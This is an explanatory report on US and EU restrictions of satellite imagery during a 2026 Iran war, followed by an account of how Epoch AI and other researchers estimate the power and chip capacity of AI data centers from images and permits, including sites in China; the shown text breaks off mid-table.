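Since 1992 every American company that operates an imaging satellite has needed a license from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. The license allows the government to restrict the collection or distribution of images for reasons of national security, a power known as shutter control. Because a shutter-control order goes to a satellite operator rather than a newspaper, it is hard for news organizations to challenge as a violation of press freedom.

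According to CJR, the government had never formally invoked this power as of May 2026. A 2020 update to the rules had narrowed it. In that update, the government acknowledged that foreign satellites could produce much of the same data and promised that restrictions would cover only the "smallest area" and last only for "the shortest period necessary." An order to withhold images of the whole region indefinitely would have been hard to justify under that standard. But these limits apply to orders, and Washington had only made a request. Opponents also have much less to challenge in court when compliance is voluntary.

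Companies have strong financial reasons to agree to withhold images. Some satellite operators get as much as 59 percent of their revenue from US defense and intelligence agencies, according to the Israeli news site MigNews (2026), citing a New York Times investigation. Planet still sells to newsrooms, insurers and commodity traders, but defense and intelligence is the fastest-growing part of its business and expanded by more than 50 percent in 2025. Intelligence officials have confirmed that they give companies guidance about sensitive areas.

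The government can also buy the images, as it did in 2001 when it bought all of IKONOS's capacity over Afghanistan. It paid the company in full and did not have to order it to withhold anything. This was practical because IKONOS was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in such detail. Planet alone now has more than 200 satellites, so buying every image of a region would cost far more than asking companies not to sell them.

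Governments and companies had limited satellite images before the 2026 war. US law restricted sharp images of Israel until 2020, according to Newswav's *Satellite imagery restricted amid Iran conflict, report says*. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Planet and Vantor both limited or delayed images of the area. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory that Russia could exploit. In 2025 the Trump administration paused military aid and intelligence to Ukraine and temporarily suspended the country's access to unclassified images that the US government buys from companies.

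Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, called the 2026 limits "business as usual" and said the only difference was that the public knew about them. But their area and duration were unprecedented. The 2025 suspension also differed from the other restrictions because it withheld images from an ally at war and did not affect public access.

### Protecting troops or hiding embarrassment

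Recent satellite images posed a real danger to American forces. Iran was attacking their bases with missiles and drones, and an image can show where aircraft are parked or which radar is still working. A company that sells the same image to many customers can't control who sees it. Officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran was using commercial images to choose targets. Sam Lair, who had matched Kim Jong Un's centrifuge hall to the annex at Kangson, accepted this argument for delaying the release of images.

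Lair did not think the targeting risk justified an indefinite hold. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told CJR. Even one day makes a large difference for moving targets. A ship sailing at 20 knots covers 480 nautical miles (about 890 kilometers) in 24 hours, so a day-old image gives an attacker little idea of where to aim. Lair guessed that the government was embarrassed by what open sources had revealed about the war, such as the deaths at the school and those of American service members.

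The dates of the withheld images support Lair's objection. On April 4, images taken up to March 21 had already passed the 14-day delay, but Planet withheld everything back to about March 9.

An enemy can still use old images of fixed targets. Iran could use a three-week-old picture of a base to check whether its missiles had hit a radar and decide whether to fire again. This is a better argument for a long hold than the danger to ships or aircraft, but it is weaker if Iran could get such images elsewhere. Iran had its own satellite images of the bases, and CJR reported in May that there was no evidence that it had used any from an American company. But outsiders would have found such use hard to detect.

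The need to protect troops also doesn't easily explain the area the restrictions covered. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that they extended to Gaza and southern Lebanon, including places where US forces are not officially stationed. MigNews lists similar gaps in imagery over Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete, South Sudan and Edwards Air Force Base in California.

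The evidence that embarrassment was the motive is mostly circumstantial. Early images had shown more damage to American bases than the administration acknowledged, and the restrictions followed soon after. But the blackout also hid evidence that supported the US account. Jeremy Binnie, a defense expert at Janes, told the BBC that the damage in the restored images was consistent with American and Israeli descriptions of their campaign. The government's stated reason justifies a delay of days or weeks much better than it justifies what Planet did in April, but that doesn't prove the real reason was embarrassment.

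### Checking Iran's images of American bases

The Washington Post counted the damage to US bases without recent American images. Iran had released satellite pictures showing more than a hundred successful strikes on sites used by the United States and its partners. Reporters compared these with the latest sharp images they could get from Planet and with coarser ones from Copernicus, the European Union's satellite program. The before-and-after comparisons suggested that Iran's pictures were genuine. The reporters also searched older Planet images separately and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's pictures did not show.

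By one count, Iran damaged or destroyed 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. These included several radar systems that warn of incoming attacks.

Iran had reason to choose pictures of successful strikes, so the count can't show how often its weapons missed. The reporters could also have overlooked damage that neither Iran nor the available Planet images showed. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that with recent Planet images, their analysis would have been more precise and they could have been fully confident that Iran's pictures were genuine.

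Checking suspect images against those from an independent satellite matters more when images are scarce. see.mv's *Satellite firms reportedly restrict access to Middle East imagery* reports that analysts warned the restrictions could help AI-generated misinformation spread. If a forger adds a destroyed hangar to a sharp image, an independent satellite should show no change at that spot. Copernicus's 10-meter pixels are fine enough to check a hangar 50 meters wide, which spans five pixels, but not to expose a fake three-meter hole in its roof.

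### Radar and other substitutes

Other researchers bought images from European, South American and Asian satellites through resellers. Airbus charged in the low hundreds of dollars for an image. Free Copernicus images were detailed enough to show large events. The New York Times used them to show how Israel was destroying towns in southern Lebanon, and Reuters used them to find a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometers near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. For New Lines Magazine, the journalist Chris Osieck and his colleagues investigated Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran by combining weather-satellite data on smoke and wind with geolocated videos.

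Bellingcat published a free damage map on April 7, built from Sentinel-1 radar images, according to MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through*. The software applies a statistical test to each pixel. In simplified form:

t = (average echo after − average echo before) ÷ normal variation in that difference

A collapsed building reflects radar differently from an intact one, so a large value of t, positive or negative, may indicate damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the echo from one pixel rises from 10 to 14. If the difference normally varies by 1, t is 4 and the change is unlikely to be chance. If it normally varies by 4, t is only 1 and the change could easily be chance. Even a large value doesn't show what caused the change. Researchers working on Gaza had combined European satellite data with sharp American images to identify the type of building and weapon, but the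 restrictions cut off the American images.

Videos from the ground were also scarce because Iran's strict internet blackout limited what civilians could send abroad, according to Michigan Public (2026). Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said the loss of satellite images mattered most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, "when narratives are still contested." Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said a delay in receiving images mainly made investigators' early conclusions less certain.

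None of these substitutes fully replaced Planet's sharper daily coverage. An investigator who already knows a location can buy an Airbus image of it or examine its radar record, but it is much harder to use these sources to find an event that nobody has reported, as Lewis and Eveleth did at Yumen. Logan Williams of Bellingcat said that his team had used Planet to find new stories and to follow ships that smuggle stolen grain and often hide or falsify their positions. Several reporters told CJR about stories they would have done if they had kept their access.

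### Delays in Europe's free images

The free European images were also restricted. On May 26 US officials asked the European Union to delay releasing Sentinel images of the Gulf by 24 hours, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). EU governments agreed in a decision dated July 13. Two weeks later they withdrew the published text and declared it void, but the delay continued.

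That October, *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (Williams, 2026) compared when Sentinel images of different places became available and found 24-hour delays in four regions. The delay in one region, which covered Gaza and parts of Israel and the West Bank, had begun on March 28 without any announcement. The region's edge ran through the West Bank city of Hebron. After Israeli forces demolished homes there, a satellite photographed the city on October 26, but researchers could not see the western half until the next day.

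An EU spokesperson told Williams that the delay was about threats from the wider war, including Iran's attacks on its neighbors, and not about events in Gaza. On November 5, the European Commission acknowledged "restrictive measures" but would not confirm which areas they covered, according to Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). The EU had done something similar in spring 2025, when images of the Red Sea disappeared for 24 to 48 hours at a time during American strikes on Yemen. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* suggests the aim may have been to make targeting harder.

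A one-day delay is much easier to defend than an indefinite hold, because it protects ships and still lets researchers document destruction soon afterward. Keeping the delay secret is harder to defend, because a researcher who doesn't know about it could mistake a missing image for a technical fault.

### Chinese suppliers and the sanctions of May 2026

American restrictions could not stop foreign companies from photographing the same bases. Several news organizations reported that Iran was getting targeting data from Russia and images from China. On May 8 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with satellite images. One of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024, according to the Financial Times. Another, MizarVision, had published images showing US military activity during the war.

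Restricting American images while punishing Chinese suppliers could be a consistent policy, but it would protect troops only if it stopped images from both. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that it did, saying that after American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. If so, Iran could still get images while many journalists and aid groups could not, and American companies would lose business.

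### Dependence on a few suppliers

Jassem (2026) points out in *Iran war has shown the world the limits of US satellite dominance* that Planet and Vantor have for decades supplied much of what the public sees of distant wars and disasters. Strick called the reliance on single vendors "clearly fragile." After Ukraine lost access in 2025, Vantor saw more interest from governments that wanted satellites under their own control.

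Newsrooms and charities can't usually afford a satellite. Common Space, a nonprofit cofounded by former Vantor employee Bill Greer, wants to build one for humanitarian and journalistic use. It would first have to raise the money, find a country outside US control to operate from, and prevent armed groups from misusing the images. Researchers cited in UN-SPIDER's *The oil slick creeping toward Iran's Hara wetlands* have called for a publicly funded program of high-resolution satellites. Public funding would lower the cost to users, but Europe's delays show that governments also restrict images from satellites they own.

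The Trump administration has cut funding for the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study handing it over to private companies, which could face the same pressure as Planet. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs think the plan could give officials more leverage over what those companies release.

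## Measuring AI data centers from images and permits

Vantor and Airbus, two of the companies whose images journalists wanted during the Iran war, also supply images to researchers who measure AI data centers. These buildings house specialized chips for training and running AI models, and the largest can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Companies announce many of them and could hardly hide buildings of that size, but they seldom disclose how many chips are inside or when each building starts running. The secrecy is mostly commercial, and the owners usually don't try to disguise the sites from satellites, so they are easier to study than a covert enrichment plant.

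The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. In November 2025 it opened a free database of 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By late 2026 Epoch AI covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment. It expresses their computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity.

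### Finding a site

A search for a data center usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. After The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The researchers found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking nearby for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio.

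Lewis and Eveleth also got from Jilantai to Yumen by comparing an unknown building with a known one, but they were searching an empty desert. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers from images alone, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch AI therefore depends heavily on someone else mentioning a site first.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The figure for world capacity comes from a separate estimate of chip sales, so an error in that estimate would change the percentage even if every site estimate were correct. Much of the missing capacity could be in smaller sites, and Epoch AI warns that data centers under 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a significant amount. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026),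 a paper on verifying AI agreements, cites an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 MW worldwide, and describes that range as a likely undercount.

Company announcements alone would leave out more than images and permits do. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public reports and covered between 20 and 37 percent of the H100s that Nvidia had produced by late 2024, but a much smaller share of Google's own AI chips. Nvidia has reason to publicize big installations because it wants to attract customers, whereas Google keeps its chips for its own data centers and gains little from describing them. Google's data centers still need cooling equipment, which satellite images can show even if Google hasn't announced the site.

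### Three signatures and a permit

Epoch AI looks for three signatures that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling equipment.** Rectangular units with fans on top stand beside the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel engines in long, narrow boxes, lined up along the building. They have no fans on top, though exhaust stacks may be visible.
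- **A substation.** In the United States this is typically a gray slab with transformers and cables. In some other countries a building encloses it.

A warehouse may have the same large, flat, pale roof, but it will have trucks and loading bays along its sides. Any one signature could mislead an analyst. A substation near a data center may serve another customer, and a large electrical load may belong to a cryptocurrency mine rather than an AI data center. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The amount of cooling is more informative than its presence. The textile mill at al-Hasakah had air conditioning, but not enough to remove hundreds of megawatts of heat.

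Permits supply details that images can't. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators. The permit lists the number of generators and their capacity, and the application may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, in which case the generators' combined capacity gives a rough estimate of the site's total power. At the largest AI sites, however, backup capacity is increasingly well below the peak. Local governments also differ in what they publish, and in many countries permit records aren't online.

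Free Sentinel-2 images can show when crews cleared the land and put on the roofs. Counting cooling fans requires images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better. At 30 centimeters, a 5.5-meter fan on a large cooling tower spans about 18 pixels, but a one-meter fan spans only about three.

### From fans to H100-equivalents

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center's cooling equipment has to remove heat at about the rate the computers draw power. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. Analysts can therefore use measurements of the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers draw.

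The first is to convert cooling into IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. The second step adds the electricity for cooling and everything else on the site:

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. Stargate Abilene is a Texas site where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle. Its first two buildings have an estimated 206 MW of IT power, so at a PUE of 1.4 their total power is about 288 MW.

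The third step turns power into a number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. The power per chip comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, so the researchers first have to identify the chip.

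Finally, they convert the chips to a common unit:

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. It believes most of the largest training runs use this low-precision format. In November 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of Abilene's IT power by 206 MW and its chip count by 100,800 Nvidia B300s, or one for every 2.04 kilowatts. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the estimate rose by about 255,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

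Epoch AI also publishes a cost for each site, which it calculates by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt. The cost figures therefore provide no independent check on the power figures.

### Google's site in Omaha

Epoch AI uses a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, to test its cooling model. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's caption gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW and compares it with a permit that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry rule of thumb, 3 gallons per minute supports one "cooling tower ton," which is 4,396 watts of heat:

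144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures are within 1 percent of each other, but the permit's figure covers 14 towers in two buildings, according to *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008*, a draft published in 2025 by Nebraska's environmental agency (NDEE). Seven towers would provide only about 106 MW, so the caption's 210.5 MW is probably also the total for both buildings, even though the image shows one. That would fit Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which gives each building 79 MW of IT power. If one building had 210.5 MW of cooling, it would have nearly three times as much as its computers needed.

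The generators listed in the same permit support this reading. The 81 main engines can together burn about 590 MW of fuel. If they convert 40 percent of that into electricity, a typical share for large diesels, they can supply about 236 MW. Two buildings with 79 MW of IT power each would need about 190 MW at a PUE of 1.2, which leaves a reasonable margin for engines that fail to start.

Despite the match, the ratio of 105 MW of cooling to 79 MW of IT power is about 1.33, which is more than a PUE of 1.2 should allow. Epoch AI may have adjusted its estimate for this site, such as by treating some of the cooling as spare.

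The permit names Westwood Solutions LLC rather than Google, so anyone searching the state's records for "Google" would miss it. A later notice from the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, *Westwood Solutions LLC*, listed 24 more two-fan towers and 76 more main generators proposed in July 2026. If the new towers are the same size, they could cool about three more buildings. Epoch AI had based its forecast of a fourth and fifth building mainly on cleared land, so the notice was independent evidence that Google planned to expand.

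The researchers also have to decide when a building started running. They judged that the first one at Omaha was operating in April 2024 because its roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around it had looked finished for five. They then estimated which chips Google was installing at the time:

| Omaha building | Estimated start | IT power | Computing capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|
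| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 (forecast) | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 (forecast) | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

All five buildings have the same estimated power, but the fifth would have ten times the computing capacity of the first because newer chips do more computation per watt. An analyst can't identify the chip generation from the cooling towers.

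### Accuracy and mistakes

Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For one Omaha building, that gives an 80 percent range of about 56 to 111 MW. Product specifications alone would allow a larger error, because the same cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it.

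In practice the model has done better than that. Epoch AI found the true cooling capacity at two sites and describes its estimates for them as near-perfect. Where it had another figure to compare against, such as power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's results were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the model's largest error was bigger before the adjustment. The model will probably do somewhat worse on sites outside that data.

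Using several independent sources can reduce the uncertainty. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

It is easier to tell how much power a data center can use than when it starts using it. Epoch AI had expected Abilene to reach about 600 MW on April 1, 2026. Three weeks later, a post by Oracle implied that only about half of that was operating, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. A finished shell can go a long time without chips, so the researchers look for signs of activity. In one entry, Epoch AI noted that two Abilene buildings looked complete but had fewer cars parked beside them than the first two, and concluded that they might still be starting up.

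The early forecasts were also too optimistic in at least two cases. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of total facility power in July 2026, but its later figures show the site reaching that level around November 1. It expected Meta's Prometheus to pass 1 GW in May, but by late 2026 Prometheus wasn't among the five largest sites in the database, and the fifth had only 473 MW of IT power. Part of that shortfall came from a correction to the data. An industry expert had told Epoch AI that five of the buildings it was counting did not hold the AI chips it had assigned to them, and that a large tent on the site was not for AI. Removing them from the count cut the projected capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

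The most obvious error came at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, where the model estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of its size. The researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove much more heat per fan because they evaporate water. They caught the mistake because the estimate was absurd, but they might have missed it if it had inflated a figure by only 50 percent.

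Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them and Epoch AI has to use other evidence. This exception is significant because one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium chips, and Amazon owns the largest site in the database by IT power, at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

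### The steelwork at Ajman

Checking whether a building exists is much easier than estimating what its computers can do. The Federation of American Scientists tested this in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna had announced plans in October 2024 for a 100 MW data center with 20 halls.

Khazna's first claim, announced on October 15, was that work had begun. This was accurate, since a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground. The planned data center would cover 100,000 square meters, or 1,000 of Sentinel-2's 10-meter pixels, which was enough to follow its general progress in free images.

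On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground to the east. Work could have advanced a lot in the 18 days before the announcement, but images from May and June showed what were probably concrete slabs still being laid. The steel frame seemed to be nearing completion only in August, when part of the foundation was still exposed.

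Khazna may have meant some other steel structures, but readers of the announcement would still have thought the building was about four months further along than it was. In October 2024 Khazna had promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, although such projects usually take 18 to 30 months. By April 2025 it was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase, which fitted the images much better.

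### The turbines at Colossus

The Federation's second case was Colossus, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. It had about 200,000 AI chips, and xAI generated some of the power with natural gas turbines on the site.

In spring 2025, photographs from an airplane flight made for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, showed 35 turbines. The Federation's report states that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines and calls the other 20 a "clear violation." After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

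The photographs are strong evidence of how many turbines were there, but they can't establish whether each one needed a permit, which depends on the rules for temporary equipment. The October count shows that xAI was within the limit on the number of turbines, but not how long they ran or how much they polluted.

A count at one site can also miss equipment elsewhere. xAI put gas turbines for its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, across the state line in Mississippi, where an analyst who checked only Tennessee's permits would have missed them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI suggested that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

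Colossus was also a test of how well analysts can estimate a data center's power capacity from images. The local utility had published a Google Earth picture that labeled one substation as 8 MW and the site of a planned second one as 150 MW. A satellite image from October 2025 showed a third substation about the same size as the second, which suggested another 150 MW. This agreed with the utility's plan, announced in May, for 300 MW in total: 8 MW from the first substation, 142 MW from the second and 150 MW from the third. Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. That range included the correct figure, but the substations gave a much more precise estimate because the utility had labeled two of them.

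### Chips, tenants and training runs

In late 2024 Heim and Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation, they thought it was hard to tell from an image how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. In its reply, the Federation accepts that no satellite can see a chip indoors, but argues that images can still verify construction, confirm that visible equipment exists and support broad estimates of capacity.

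Epoch AI's results since then largely answer the objection about power, at least for big sites with visible cooling. Its estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, which is accurate enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one. The objection about chips is still strong. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity at a Huawei site in China by 45 percent, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, after revising which chips it thought were there. Its power estimate for the site changed by only 1 percent.

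Epoch AI can determine the chip type at some sites from company statements. At others, it starts with the chips the owner was probably buying about three months earlier and looks for supporting details. The later buildings at Abilene had the same design as the first ones but slightly larger chillers, which suggested the same number of servers with chips that used more power. This was consistent with the B300, which Nvidia was selling in growing numbers at the time. The inference is sensible, but it depends on knowing who owns the chips.

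Epoch AI also sometimes has to guess who owns the chips. It names a chip owner for 86 of its 96 sites and a user for 71, and labels each name "confident," "likely" or "speculative." It is fairly confident that Google owns the chips at Omaha, but lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, only as a speculative user. In October 2026 it listed Meta as the speculative owner and user of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. The same update changed the expected mix of chips there and lowered the site's projected capacity from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e.

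Many AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret contracts. A tenant can take part of a building, or leave, without changing anything outside. Some campuses also mix AI with ordinary computing. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have more than 1 GW of capacity, about 500 MW of it for AI. An analyst who counted all the cooling at those sites as AI would get roughly twice SemiAnalysis's AI figure. Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* gives 333 MW for the main location there, which doesn't necessarily conflict with SemiAnalysis's estimate because the two cover different areas.

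Even an accurate chip count would not show how the chips were being used. H100e measures a site's maximum computing capacity, but a data center's average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of its capacity. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them, so a site's total may be more than a single training run could use.

Thermal images may eventually help show which buildings are busy. SatVu's first heat-sensing satellite failed in 2023, and the company launched a replacement with a resolution of 3.5 meters in March 2026. SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that its images can show which substations and cooling systems are working under load. If that proves reliable, analysts could catch mistakes like the one about Abilene's start date much sooner. But chips give off heat both when training a new model and when answering questions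 from the public, so thermal images would not easily distinguish the two.

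## Data centers in China, and whether one could be hidden

Epoch AI has also applied its methods to a campus that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, is building at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that three buildings there were running AI chips by August 2026, and estimates their IT power at 170 MW and their computing capacity at about 81,000 H100e. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

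### Fans, vapor and parked cars

Crews started clearing land for Huawei's Horinger campus in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) left out the North zone because its roofs have far fewer cooling towers than the other zones' roofs. One building there has no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so they need more cooling.

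The researchers dated the other buildings by looking for a finished exterior and then for signs of activity, such as a colored blur around the cooling fans. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color.

Water vapor was another sign. On March 5, 2026, there seemed to be vapor above some of Building 1's cooling towers but none above Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4. Vapor is easier to see in cold air, but both buildings had the same weather that day, so the difference suggested that Building 4 was not yet fully running. By May 12 its fans were blurred and cars were parked in front. The cars alone would have been weak evidence, since they could have belonged to construction workers.

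| Building | Last image before it was running | Evidence that it was running | Date | IT power | Capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 24, 2025 | Moving fans | June 11, 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 | March 5, 2026 | Moving fans, parked cars | May 12, 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 | May 12, 2026 | Moving fans | August 18, 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | – | Government notice | December 22, 2026 (forecast) | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |

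The gaps between images limit how precise the dates can be. Building 5, for example, could have started any time in the 98 days before August 18. For Building 2, a local government announcement mentioned a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23. Epoch AI took this to mean the structure was finished and allowed three more months for installing servers.

### From cooling towers to chips

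Cottier and Bye estimated from the cooling equipment that the four finished buildings could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's database lists the same buildings at 216 MW because it assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks are in use. That rate was reported for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, and Huawei's own rate could be quite different. If every rack in the three running buildings were in use, their capacity would be about 107,000 H100 equivalents instead of 81,000.

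No image shows the chips. The researchers inferred them from estimates of what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building started.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the AI buildings | Four finished buildings | Images of cooling equipment, supported by Huawei documents |
| Estimate their power capacity | 286 MW | Images and the cooling model |
| Decide which were running | Three | Images |
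| Adjust for empty racks | 170 MW | Reported occupancy of the whole district |
| Identify the chips | About 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs | Estimated sales and an assumed four-month delay |
| Convert to H100e | 81,000 | Huawei's disclosures, which put a 910C at about 0.76 H100e |

The 90 percent interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's estimated capacity. Horinger is therefore far behind Colossus 2 even if Epoch AI is somewhat wrong about the chips or the occupancy. The chip count is plausible, since it is about 11 percent of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

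### Why so few Chinese sites are on the map

Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites then in Epoch AI's database were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Chinese authorities publish few permits like the one for Google's site in Omaha, and a substation may be indoors, which hides its transformers. Company filings are also scarce. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that the biggest tenant does not file annual reports with US regulators and that several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange. Most primary sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

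Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers, for both ordinary computing and AI, with a combined capacity of over 24 GW, while Epoch AI concentrates on the largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye searched the major Chinese hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that one of the two has the equivalent of 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its user is "possibly" ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

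Much of the rest is in smaller data centers. Official Chinese figures measure AI computing in exaflops (EFLOPS). One exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, about what 1,000 H100s can do with 16-bit numbers. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 284 data centers with a total of 65.51 exaflops of AI computing. That is about 66,000 H100e, less than Horinger alone, and an average of 233 per data center, though many of the 284 may have no AI chips.

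Training large general-purpose models takes clusters of around ten thousand chips, but centers with the equivalent of a few hundred H100s can train smaller models or run existing ones, according to a 2025 report on AI computing infrastructure by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. The report also finds that use varies widely, particularly among centers built by local governments, so installed capacity is a poor guide to how much computing is done.

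### The official figure of 1,882 exaflops

On April 21, 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, announced that China's "intelligent computing power", meaning computing for AI, had reached 1,882 exaflops at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). CGTN (2026) gives the same total, measured at 16-bit precision, and reports that more than 80 percent of it is in eight national hubs and that a government monitoring platform is connected to about 1,370 exaflops, or 73 percent.

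The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) presented the announcement as a sign of a possible "dark pool" of computing power. Its comparison was with the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which doesn't estimate China's AI capacity. Operators choose whether to enter their machines, and most AI data centers aren't on the list. The Top500 also measures speed with 64-bit numbers, and an H100 can do about 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones.

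A better test is to compare the official figure with an independent count of chips. An H100 does about 0.989 petaflops at 16-bit precision, so:

1,882,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.989 PFLOPS per H100 ≈ 1.90 million H100e

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* made such a count from company sales, smuggling estimates and reports of overseas projects:

| Source of chips | Central estimate, H100e | 90% range |
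|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
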